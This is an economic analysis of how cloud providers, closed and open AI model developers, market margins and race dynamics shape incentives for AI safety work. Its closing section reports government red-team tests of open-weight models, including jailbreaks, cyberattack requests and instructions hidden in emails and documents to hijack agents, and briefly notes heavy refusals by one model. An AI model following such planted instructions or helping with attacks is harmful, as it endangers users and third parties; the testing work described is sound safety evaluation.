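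A cloud provider would also care whether its customers can reuse their experience when they switch models. Xu and colleagues find that a developer has more trouble keeping customers who can. The "learning loop" that Nadella recommends would give companies this kind of experience, making it easier for them to leave a model developer but no easier to leave Microsoft.

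## What else could explain the clouds' behaviour?

The clouds that host cheap open models also own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known closed-model developers, and sell them enormous amounts of computing. If these developers lost their markups, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would lose money on their stakes, and the developers might struggle to pay for the computing they have ordered. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that clouds want models to become commodities.

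### Stakes and computing contracts

Particle News put Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI at about $228 billion, based on OpenAI's February 2026 valuation, up from $135 billion in October 2025. *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026) announced new terms between the two companies on April 27, 2026. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030. OpenAI's payments are 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and are capped at a total of $38 billion, according to Particle News.

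Amazon added about $5 billion to its earlier $8 billion investment in Anthropic under an agreement signed in April 2026. It valued its holding at $238.7 billion on September 30 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding it Up*). Most of that is in notes, which are loans that can convert into shares, because Amazon is not allowed to own more than 12% of the company. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). At that price, Amazon's shares and notes together come to about 19% of Anthropic.

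Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and may own up to 14.99%, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Google's parent company does not disclose the size of its holding. Microsoft also owns some Anthropic shares, and Amazon plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

The computing contracts are larger still. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes $730.4 billion of signed contracts to OpenAI, including $250 billion for Azure, and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended stock market filing puts its commitments at $895.4 billion. Anthropic is not obliged to pay either total in full, because it can cancel some contracts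 early and others depend on how much capacity its suppliers deliver. Of these commitments, it owes $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the machines. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) breaks this down into at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

Minimum payments protect a cloud provider if a developer needs less computing than it expected, but not if the developer runs out of money. Microsoft would be badly exposed if OpenAI did. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results list $677 billion of contracted business that it has yet to deliver, and OpenAI's Azure commitment could be more than a third of that. OpenAI also brought in $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, in the quarter to September 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

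In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its stake in Anthropic, more than the $14.2 billion operating profit of its cloud business, AWS (Amazon, 2026). But AWS earns a profit every quarter, whereas the gain on Anthropic exists only on paper until Amazon sells, and could reverse.

### When a stake outweighs a cheaper model

In Cournot's example, a free model adds $889 to the profit from computing and wipes out the developer's $711. If several clouds share the market, each collects only its share of the $889, while its loss depends on how much of the developer it owns. A free model therefore leaves a cloud worse off if

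stake in the developer > 1.25 × share of the computing market

The table applies this to the three clouds, using Synergy's market shares for the third quarter of 2026. It treats OpenAI as the only developer in Microsoft's case and Anthropic as the only one in the other two. The gain on computing depends on whether the clouds can keep charging $60 per job once the model is free or competition between hosts lowers the price to $40.

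| Cloud | Market share | Stake | Loss on the stake | Gain on computing at $60 | Gain on computing at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 27% | $192 | $169 | $93 |
| Amazon | 26% | 19% | $135 | $231 | $127 |
| Google | 16% | Up to 15% | Up to $107 | $142 | $78 |

At $60, Amazon and Google gain from a free model, but Microsoft loses. At $40, Microsoft loses more, Amazon loses slightly, and Google loses if it owns more than 11% of Anthropic.

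Microsoft's revenue share makes its position worse. It receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue and owns 27% of the company that keeps the other 80%, so it would lose $296 in this example. The payments stop once they total $38 billion, or 20% of $190 billion in revenue. After that, Microsoft would have less reason to care about OpenAI's prices.

By these numbers, Microsoft has the least to gain from cheap models, yet its chief executive has argued hardest for interchangeable ones. The example may exaggerate Microsoft's loss, since the company also benefits when developers in which it has only a small stake have to cut their prices. Microsoft may also expect OpenAI's markup to shrink regardless of what Microsoft does, so that helping customers switch would lose it little. But its conduct could have other causes, and at least four are worth testing.

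### Customers ask for open models

A cloud provider might offer open models simply because customers want them. If so, it would add popular closed models just as eagerly. Amazon did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, offering it on Bedrock in a limited preview the day after Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new terms.

Demand for open models has grown. Their share of the tokens passing through Vercel's gateway reached 56% in August 2026. According to Mozilla, Google held first place in weekly requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, until a DeepSeek model took it on August 3. Dhruv Amin, whose company makes a tool for building apps, told Gillin that most work done by AI agents isn't hard enough to justify the price of a frontier model.

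A well-known estimate from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, seems to contradict this but roughly agrees with Vercel's data from the same time. Menlo estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for about 88% of American companies' use of models through APIs, the interfaces that let one program call another. That would leave little room for open models, and Vercel's own figure for their share in December 2025 was only 7%.

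The Vercel and Menlo figures also measure different things. Vercel counts tokens, whereas Menlo estimated shares of spending. Nagle and Yue found that closed models on OpenRouter cost six times as much per token on average in 2025. At that ratio, open models with a 56% share of tokens would account for only about 18% of spending. Vercel's customers are also software developers who chose a gateway partly because it makes switching models easy. Its data leave out large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud's catalog, and a few heavy users can change the total substantially. Neither Vercel's figure nor Menlo's includes models that companies run on their own machines.

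Mozilla's survey of developers found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models made it into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common difficulty was the cost of infrastructure, which 27% mentioned, and 23% had trouble with deployment or hosting. A cloud provider can earn money by solving these problems, even if it doesn't want to lower the price of models in general.

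Customer demand is enough to explain the clouds' catalogs, and it explains Amazon's decision to pay Moonshot for Kimi K3 better than the argument about complements does. But it doesn't explain why Nadella spent the summer of 2026 telling customers to treat models as replaceable, since a company that only follows demand has no reason to try to change it.

### Bargaining with suppliers

A cloud that resells OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could also use open models as a threat in negotiations. This is close to the squeeze that Farrell and Katz describe, but a cloud can want better terms without wanting cheaper models. In the earlier example, the cloud received 80 cents of the $4 markup on $10 of tokens. If it can use a good open model to negotiate half the markup instead, it receives $2 and the customer still pays $10, whereas under the argument about complements the customer would pay less.

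The April agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is the best-documented negotiation of this kind, and it supports the theory only modestly. Microsoft no longer has to share its own revenue, but it gave up its exclusive license and accepted a cap on what OpenAI pays. OpenAI had just arranged to buy computing from Amazon. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute that deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. So OpenAI's access to another cloud may have mattered more than Microsoft's access to other models.

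The clouds have more direct influence over Anthropic because they help to finance it. Zinner reports that Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google has promised up to $20 billion, partly dependent on Anthropic's revenue. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the revenue targets are secret. A cloud trying to eliminate Anthropic's markup would be unlikely to make its funding for Anthropic depend on the company's revenue growing.

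However, the clouds cannot simply vote for lower prices. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares that normally carries no votes. Supporting a credible alternative to Claude is therefore one of the few ways a cloud can influence what Anthropic charges. Anthropic charges premium prices, which suggests that this pressure has had little effect so far.

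### Clouds as buyers of models

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for products they sell, according to Zinner. Any large buyer would like to pay less, and one with enough engineers might build a replacement. That buyer would have no reason to share it with competitors or pass the saving on to customers.

Microsoft's wish to cut its own costs explains its use of MAI models in Copilot better than any other explanation. It also fits the Azure-only license for the models' weights, since Microsoft would save nothing by helping other clouds run them. Microsoft has not paid OpenAI a revenue share since April, so the saving from replacing an OpenAI model with an MAI model has probably come mostly from computing since then.

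The clouds may have signed the July open letter because they are buyers themselves, like Uber and the other software companies that signed it. But that cannot explain why Microsoft sells DeepSeek's models to customers, or why Amazon's chief technology officer talks publicly about customers saving money with open models, since those actions affect other companies' bills rather than Microsoft's or Amazon's.

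### Insurance against picking the wrong model

No cloud provider can know whether the most profitable models of 2030 will be open or closed, or who will make them. A provider might therefore support several competing developers and accept that some of its bets will fail.

Cournot's example shows how a stake and a computing business can insure each other. With 26% of the market and no stake, Amazon would earn $185 if the model were sold at a markup, $416 if it were free and computing cost $60 per job, and $312 if it were free but competition lowered the price of computing to $40. A 19% stake would add $135 in the first case, raising Amazon's profit to $320. Its profit would then range from $312 to $416, instead of from $185 to $416.

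Amazon and Microsoft are spreading their money across Anthropic, OpenAI and their own models, and Google owns part of Anthropic while competing with it through Gemini. Microsoft has also given insurance as a reason for its approach. Suleyman wrote that any model Microsoft relied on might disappear.

Insurance also explains the clouds' own frontier models better than the complements argument does. If Gemini were the only paid model in Cournot's example, making it free would cost Google $711 and bring it only $142 from computing. Google therefore has a strong reason to keep a successful Gemini closed and profitable, but its cloud business would still protect it if models became commodities. An in-house model also gives a cloud something to sell if an outside developer moves to a competitor or stops offering its models.

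The insurance explanation fits almost any mixture of investments, which is a weakness. A cloud that put everything into one developer would be evidence against it, and Microsoft came close to doing that with OpenAI before 2025. Insurance can also explain why Microsoft prepares for models to become cheap, but not why it encourages this, since a well-insured cloud should not care much whether it happens.

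### Developers that make computing interchangeable

Model developers can use the same strategy against the clouds. Computing is the complement to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and a developer can make suppliers compete on price if its models can run on any cloud and any chip. In the version of Cournot's example with a paid model and competing clouds, the developer earns $1,600 and the clouds earn nothing.

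OpenAI and Anthropic now each get computing power from several suppliers. OpenAI has contracts for about $300 billion with Oracle as well as the $250 billion with Microsoft, according to AIStockWire, and it has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips from 2027. Anthropic can use up to five gigawatts of Trainium. It also uses Google's chips and rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI under contracts worth up to $120.5 billion. Zinner reports that either side can cancel those contracts on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models, so none of the three can attract customers from the other two just by offering them.

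But Anthropic may have had a simpler reason to sign so many contracts. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, the company was scrambling to meet an unforeseen surge in demand. A developer that takes whatever capacity it can find will end up with many suppliers, whether or not it set out to weaken them.

The contracts also limit how far the strategy can go. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable, so Anthropic can choose where to add capacity but cannot easily move its existing business. While machines are scarce, their owners also have the advantage. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $5 billion, or 29% of its revenue, on short-term computing, and its operating result fell from a $974 million profit in the previous quarter to a $567 million loss (Rijo). This situation is close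 to the fixed-capacity case, in which a cloud collects much of the money that would otherwise go to the developer.

### Have open models ended the profits on closed ones?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, March 2026) argues that the clouds have already won this contest. It describes models as "interchangeable inference engines" whose prices are falling towards the cost of running them. Grogan concludes that expensive training gives a developer no lasting protection, because DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's best models at a reported training cost of under $6 million. In this account, open models eliminated the extra profit on closed models before the developers of closed models could collect much of it.

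Grogan also offers an explanation for the clouds' stakes in AI developers. A cloud invests in a developer, which spends the money on that cloud's computing. The spending adds to the cloud's revenue and helps justify a higher valuation for the developer in its next funding round, which raises the value of the cloud's stake. Since the cloud gains from high spending, it does not press the developer to economize. Grogan expected this to end when the developers went public, because independent investors would then judge them by their earnings.

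Anthropic's results in 2026 do not fit the claim about profits. Grogan put its annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. If competition had pushed its prices down to the cost of computing, that cost would have equalled almost all of its revenue. But Zinner reports that its spending on computing and infrastructure fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

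Grogan's account of circular financing fits 2025, when Anthropic's computing bill far exceeded its sales and investors covered the difference. It fits 2026 less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. So customers, not investors, were paying for most of the computing. Public investors then valued Anthropic at about four times the $380 billion that private investors had agreed on in February, though that price reflects hopes about future profits that may prove wrong.

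OpenAI's profits are harder to judge. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but added $207 million a year later (Microsoft). These accounting figures can include changes in the value of the stake as well as OpenAI's results, so they do not show whether OpenAI made money.

Grogan is more convincing on why clouds are harder to replace than models. Customers' data and software tie them to their existing cloud, and a new provider may need years to get the security approvals required for government work. A program can switch to a different model much faster. Developers of closed models also have little time to profit from a lead. Mozilla found that on September 1 the four highest-ranked models in a leading index were closed and the next four were open, and estimated that open models were about four months behind. Anthropic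 and OpenAI can therefore charge a markup only as long as they keep improving their models, and they need the clouds' machines to do that.

### How the explanations compare with the evidence

The table compares the complements argument with the four rival explanations. "Allows" means that an explanation is compatible with an action but gives no particular reason to expect it.

| Action | Cheaper complements | Customer demand | Bargaining power | Clouds as buyers | Insurance |
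|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting open models beside closed ones | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts | Allows | Predicts |
| Amazon sharing revenue with Moonshot | Allows | Predicts | Allows | Allows | Predicts |
| Nadella urging customers to stay able to switch models | Predicts | Allows | Predicts | Allows | Allows |
| Microsoft using MAI models in Copilot | Allows | Allows | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |
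| Keeping the best in-house models closed | Counts against | Allows | Allows | Predicts | Predicts |
| Owning large stakes in closed-model developers | Counts against | Allows | Allows | Allows | Predicts |
| Alibaba cutting model prices while raising computing prices | Predicts | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |

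## How do thin margins on models change the incentive to invest in their safety?

A developer earns little from a model that has become a commodity. Safety work is mostly a fixed cost that does not shrink with the markup, so the developer may do less of it. A developer that expects little future profit also has little to lose if an accident drives its customers away.

In the earlier example, $10 worth of tokens included a $4 markup. At that rate a developer has to sell 3.75 million such batches to pay for $15 million of safety work. With a markup of 40 cents, it has to sell 37.5 million.

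Investors can cover a developer's shortage of cash if they expect the company to be worth a lot later. For example, they valued Moonshot at about 100 times its annual revenue. Having little to lose is harder to fix, because it gives even a developer with plenty of cash little financial reason to spend it on safety.

### Future profit as a guarantee of quality

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that the prospect of future sales can stop a company from selling poor quality at a high price, even when customers cannot judge the product before buying it and no court enforces the company's promises. A company that cheats saves money once, but customers who find out never buy from it again. It therefore keeps its promise only if its future profits are worth more than the saving.

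Suppose a company could save $100 by cheating on quality, and the interest rate is 5%. A profit of $5 a year forever is worth $100 today, so the company stays honest only if it earns more than $5 a year. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the company earns nothing and will always cheat. Klein and Leffler reached this result even though they assumed every customer learns of the cheating before the next purchase. Customers who understand the company's position will not pay extra for promised quality, so nobody supplies that quality.

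A company stands to lose the amount by which its price exceeds the costs it would save by closing down, even if that amount is not pure profit. A developer cannot get back what it spent on training, so a price that only repays the training still gives it something to lose. But when many hosts offer a permissively licensed open-weight model at the cost of computing, that price does not repay its developer for the training.

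The company also needs more profit to have a reason to stay honest if a rival might take its customers anyway. With a 20% chance each year of losing them all, it has to earn about $31 a year instead of $5. AI developers face this risk, since Mozilla estimated that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

Rasmusen and Perri (2001) object in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* that customers in this theory have to know what the product costs to make, or they cannot tell whether its price includes a profit worth protecting. Buyers of AI models rarely know this, and an expensive model may just need more computing. In Rasmusen and Perri's own version, companies that can produce high quality cheaply spend money conspicuously to show that they earn a good markup.

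### When safety work pays for itself

In this invented example, safety work costs $15 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 4% to 1%. That lowers a company's expected yearly loss by 3% of what an incident would cost it, so the work pays for itself only if an incident would cost the company more than $500 million.

| Company | Value at stake | Share lost in an incident | Expected loss avoided each year | Does spending 15 pay? |
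|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a high markup | 2,000 | 100% | 60 | Yes |
| Developer with a thin markup | 200 | 100% | 6 | No |
| Developer with a high markup, most harm falling on others | 2,000 | 20% | 12 | No |
| Cloud that customers hardly blame | 10,000 | 3% | 9 | No |
| Cloud that customers do blame | 10,000 | 10% | 30 | Yes |

The developers with 2,000 and 200 at stake could be the same company before and after competition removes nine tenths of its markup. Its model is just as dangerous and the safety work just as effective, but the company no longer profits from doing it. A cloud provider worth 10,000 has far more to lose, but it invests only if an incident would cost it more than 5% of its value.

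None of these companies counts the harm to outsiders. If an incident also did 20,000 of harm to them, the safety work would prevent an expected 600 of that harm each year at a cost of 15, but the developer with a thin markup would still not do it.

Higher profits would not fully solve this. Suppose another safety program, costing 100 a year, could eliminate the remaining 1% chance. It would spare outsiders an expected loss of 200 a year, but the developer with 2,000 at stake would save only 20, because it cannot lose more than it has. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) similarly note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies may give catastrophes too little weight if they can't lose more than they are able to pay.

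### Harms to customers and harms to other people

Askell and her co-authors, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, start from the standard view that customers, liability law and regulation push companies to make safe products. They argue that all three are weaker for AI than in most industries. Customers can punish an unsafe product only if they can recognize one, and they can't inspect a complex AI model any more than they can inspect the software that flies a plane. Developers may not know how safe their models are either. Many of the people AI systems could harm are not customers.

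Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which a government might buy to suppress political speech. The people being watched have no say in the purchase. A seller that added safeguards would bear the cost, while most of the benefit would go to people who pay it nothing. Microsoft asked for regulation of the technology for this reason.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | Does the market reward preventing it? |
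|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and failed tasks | The customer | Yes, once customers notice |
| Bad advice from a company's chatbot | The company and the people it serves | Partly, through the company's reputation |
| Help with fraud, cyberattacks or weapons | Victims who never bought the model | Hardly, and some buyers want this help |
| Sexual images of real people made without their consent | The people shown | Hardly |
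| An AI system that its developer can no longer control | Potentially everyone, including the developer | Only up to the developer's own loss |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. Harm from an open-weight model is especially hard to trace, because anyone can run a modified copy privately.

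Thin margins should reduce investment in reliability less than investment in preventing misuse. If customers notice that one model makes fewer mistakes, its developer can charge more because the model is no longer interchangeable with the others. A safeguard that stops a stranger from writing a computer virus does nothing for the ordinary customer, and may be a nuisance if it also makes the model refuse some harmless requests.

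*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how much safety work customers would pay for. In this theory, one developer sells access to a model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer travelers' questions. If the model gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the harm falls on the travel agency rather than the developer. The developer still has a reason to make the model safer, because it can then negotiate a higher fee.

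A developer receives only part of what a safety improvement is worth to its customers, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The weaker its bargaining position, the less it invests. Suppose that four times as much safety training data from the developer is worth only twice as much to each customer. By Tsoy's formulas, halving the developer's bargaining power then cuts the amount of data to about a quarter, as long as the customers also do their own safety training. Commoditization would weaken a developer's bargaining position because its customers could threaten to switch.

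In this case, the customers make up the whole shortfall. Their final products are as safe as before, but each customer pays separately for work that the developer could have done once for all of them. Safety falls only if customers were leaving all the work to the developer. Tsoy also finds that the developer invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the token, which is how most developers charge other businesses.

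However, customers make up the shortfall only because the accidents cost them money. They would have no such reason to prevent harm to strangers, and Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the analysis.

### Dearer computing and the safety tax

If cloud providers charge more for computing as models get cheaper, this also affects safety, because developers need computing both to improve their models and to make them safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied how developers divide their computing between the two. Each developer's chance of winning a prize equals its share of the total performance of all the models. Nobody wins the prize if there is a disaster, and every developer may also have to pay a cost. Performance and safety depend on computing as follows:

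performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder a model becomes to keep safe as it gets more capable. A high θ means a large "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

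When the developers are identical, dearer computing makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α / β

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that cheaper computing leads a developer to double both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 and stay the same if θ is 1. If θ is 2, they get 29% worse, because the model's new abilities create danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. More expensive computing reverses these effects. Jensen and colleagues tested the condition by solving for the developers' best choices at many parameter values, but they did not prove it for every case.

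θ probably differs between kinds of harm. It can be low or even negative when only safe products sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. θ is likely to be higher for misuse, since a model that is better at programming is usually also better at finding ways to break into computers. More expensive computing might then make models less reliable but also less dangerous to outsiders.

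The same formulas can show the effect of thin margins. If the prize and each developer's loss from a disaster both fall by half, developers respond just as they would if the price of computing had doubled. So thinner margins make a disaster less likely when θ is above α / β and more likely when it is below.

In the invented example, the danger from the model was fixed, and a developer with less at stake always had less reason to spend on safety. But in the analysis by Jensen and colleagues, a developer with less to gain also spends less on making its model more powerful. If power is what makes the model dangerous, this can reduce the danger more than the loss of safety work increases it.

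Cloud providers also give some developers cheaper computing than others. Jensen and colleagues mention Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example. They find that a very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster unlikely, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that a more powerful model earns the developer nothing extra once it is sure to win. A moderate subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to a developer somewhat more careful than its competitors.

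### Does a smaller prize slow the race?

A developer that hurries to release a model before its competitors may skip or shorten tests, which gives the others a reason to do the same. They can all end up in the same competitive position as before, but with riskier models. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and say it is less likely if being first brings little advantage. Commoditization reduces that advantage. An article in Lawfare argues that being first already gives AI developers little advantage, because competitors quickly copy what they learn and few AI products become more useful as more people use them.

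Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the size of the prize could matter. Three developers each decide how much of their computing to use for building more powerful models. A developer that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any of the three would destroy the value of all of them. Each developer agrees to one more month of delay only if it reduces the total risk by at least

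N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly interest rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Risk is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period, which is not quite the same as a probability. Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, so the threshold is about 8.3%. If π falls to one quarter, the threshold falls to 4.5%, and developers accept delays they would have refused before. They cut the share of computing they use to build more powerful models from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

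These probabilities come from one pessimistic scenario, and Gan presents them as illustrations rather than forecasts. The direction of the effect is more informative, but it depends on how commoditization affects π. Developers slow down if commoditization shrinks the winner's prize but leaves most of their other value intact, while their speed stays the same if both shrink in the same proportion, because π does not change. A company like Google, which has large businesses that do not depend on leading in AI, should therefore be less tempted to race than a start-up that has only its model.

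Commoditization may also bring in more competitors, which makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's calculations, the chance of a catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

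Sharing research could slow the race much more than a smaller prize would. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about building more powerful models, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. Gan calculates that developers would then go as slowly as if they had agreed on a common speed, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 6%. Open-weight releases share much less. A developer usually publishes a finished model, often after selling access to it for a while, and can keep its training methods and its next model secret.

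Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies release AI too early when being first brings an advantage, and that this becomes more likely as their systems grow more alike. But a company may also wait and learn from its competitors' mistakes. Commoditization could therefore encourage early release by making models easier to substitute for one another, or discourage it by reducing the reward for being first.

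A developer close to failure may care little about the long term. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can race or slow down to let safety research catch up, and finds that the companies are more likely to slow down if they value future income highly. Thin margins could make a developer less likely to slow down if they leave it worried about surviving the next few months.

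People react to falling behind as well as to the size of the prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Their early choices, their opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind all led to unsafe choices. Their general willingness to take risks could not alone explain these choices. If commoditization keeps developers close together in the race, each may fear falling behind more often. But the volunteers were playing a simple game, and managers of real companies, who have advisers, budgets and legal duties, may behave differently.

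High margins do not guarantee safety spending either, because a developer can use the money to go faster. Even if it spends more on safety, it may lose part of the benefit by racing harder. In Gan's model, when every developer's share of computing used for safety rose from 5% to 25%, developers raced harder and the chance of a catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%. With a common limit on speed, the same safety work lowered the chance to 4%.

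Vipra and Korinek describe a similar difficulty with monopoly. If a market has only one or a few developers, they may face less pressure to release models early and may take more account of the risks. But customers then have fewer alternatives if a model is unsafe, so developers have less reason to worry about losing them.

### Sharing the cost of safety work

Developers with little profit could still make their models safer if they shared the cost. Suppose ten developers each have 200 at stake, as in the invented example, and the same safety method works for all their models. The method costs 15 a year and saves each developer an expected loss of 6, so it is not worth paying for alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays only 1.5 to avoid that loss. The $500 open model was likewise worth paying for when the three clouds shared the cost, but not for any one of them.

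Published safety methods are cheap to copy, so one wealthy developer could also help many poorer ones. But each developer still has to pay to apply a method and test its own model, and a method that works on one model may not work on another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that developers may also avoid joint research because they fear breaking competition law.

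Some customers pay more for a supplier they trust, as Amazon's customers did for DeepSeek's R1 model. But DeepSeek received none of that money, so the higher price gave Amazon a reason to protect its service without giving DeepSeek any new reason to make the model safer.

A cloud provider could pay for model-level safety work itself. Klein and Leffler argue that a company with many products has more reason to keep each of them good if customers who receive one bad product also stop buying the others. A cloud provider that promotes a model also puts its storage and database sales at risk if the model is bad, so it could have a much stronger incentive than the model's developer to make the model safe.

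This works only if customers blame the cloud provider for an incident. A provider with thousands of models in its catalog can say the models are not its own products, as Microsoft does with Kimi K3. The less customers hold the provider responsible, the smaller the share of its value an incident puts at risk. The law could hold the provider responsible even if customers do not.

Open weights also weaken the incentive, because other hosts get the safer model for free. Suppose the cloud in the invented example runs only a third of all copies, and customers blame it only for incidents on its own machines. The safety work then reduces its chance of being blamed by one percentage point instead of three. The work is profitable only if an incident would cost the cloud more than 1,500, which is 15% of its value, up from 5%. The cloud would do better to invest in filters on its own service, since they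 protect only its own copies. A provider that keeps every copy on its own machines, as Microsoft does with the models it licenses only on Azure, does not have this problem.

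## How safe are the cheap and open models that clouds sell?

If thin profit margins weaken safety work, the cheapest models should have the weakest safeguards, especially against uses that harm people other than the customer. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested leading open-weight models in 2025 and 2026 and found that the models' safeguards did little to stop people from using them for hacking. But the cheapest models also tend to have open weights and come from young Chinese companies, so it is hard to tell how much low prices contribute to the weak safeguards.

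### Tests of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but its safeguards were uneven. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building attacks on known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

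The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, a starker result than CAISI's, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The wording of the tasks may explain why CAISI's results differed, since GLM-5.2 seems to refuse people who state a bad purpose but not people who just give it a task.

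GLM-5.2 was better at protecting its own user. CAISI hid an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to test whether an AI agent that read them would follow them. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open models, but not for as long as American closed models.

Thin margins should produce this pattern, because a hijacked agent harms a paying customer, while a biological attack harms strangers. But Z.ai has a lot to lose. In July 2026 the stock market valued it at about $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, so its investors must expect large profits, which a serious incident could endanger.

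CAISI's comparison also favors the American models, because CAISI tested them with their developers' filters but tested the open models without any, as someone running them privately would use them. Part of the gap therefore comes from the filters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did not test the versions that clouds sell, which may have their own filters.

An earlier CAISI evaluation, in September 2025, found a much wider gap. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, quoted the US commerce secretary in its announcement as saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to win, although CAISI also reported GLM-5.2's good results.

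UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. In the first of two tests in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models tried to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks and earned points for each stage they reached. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

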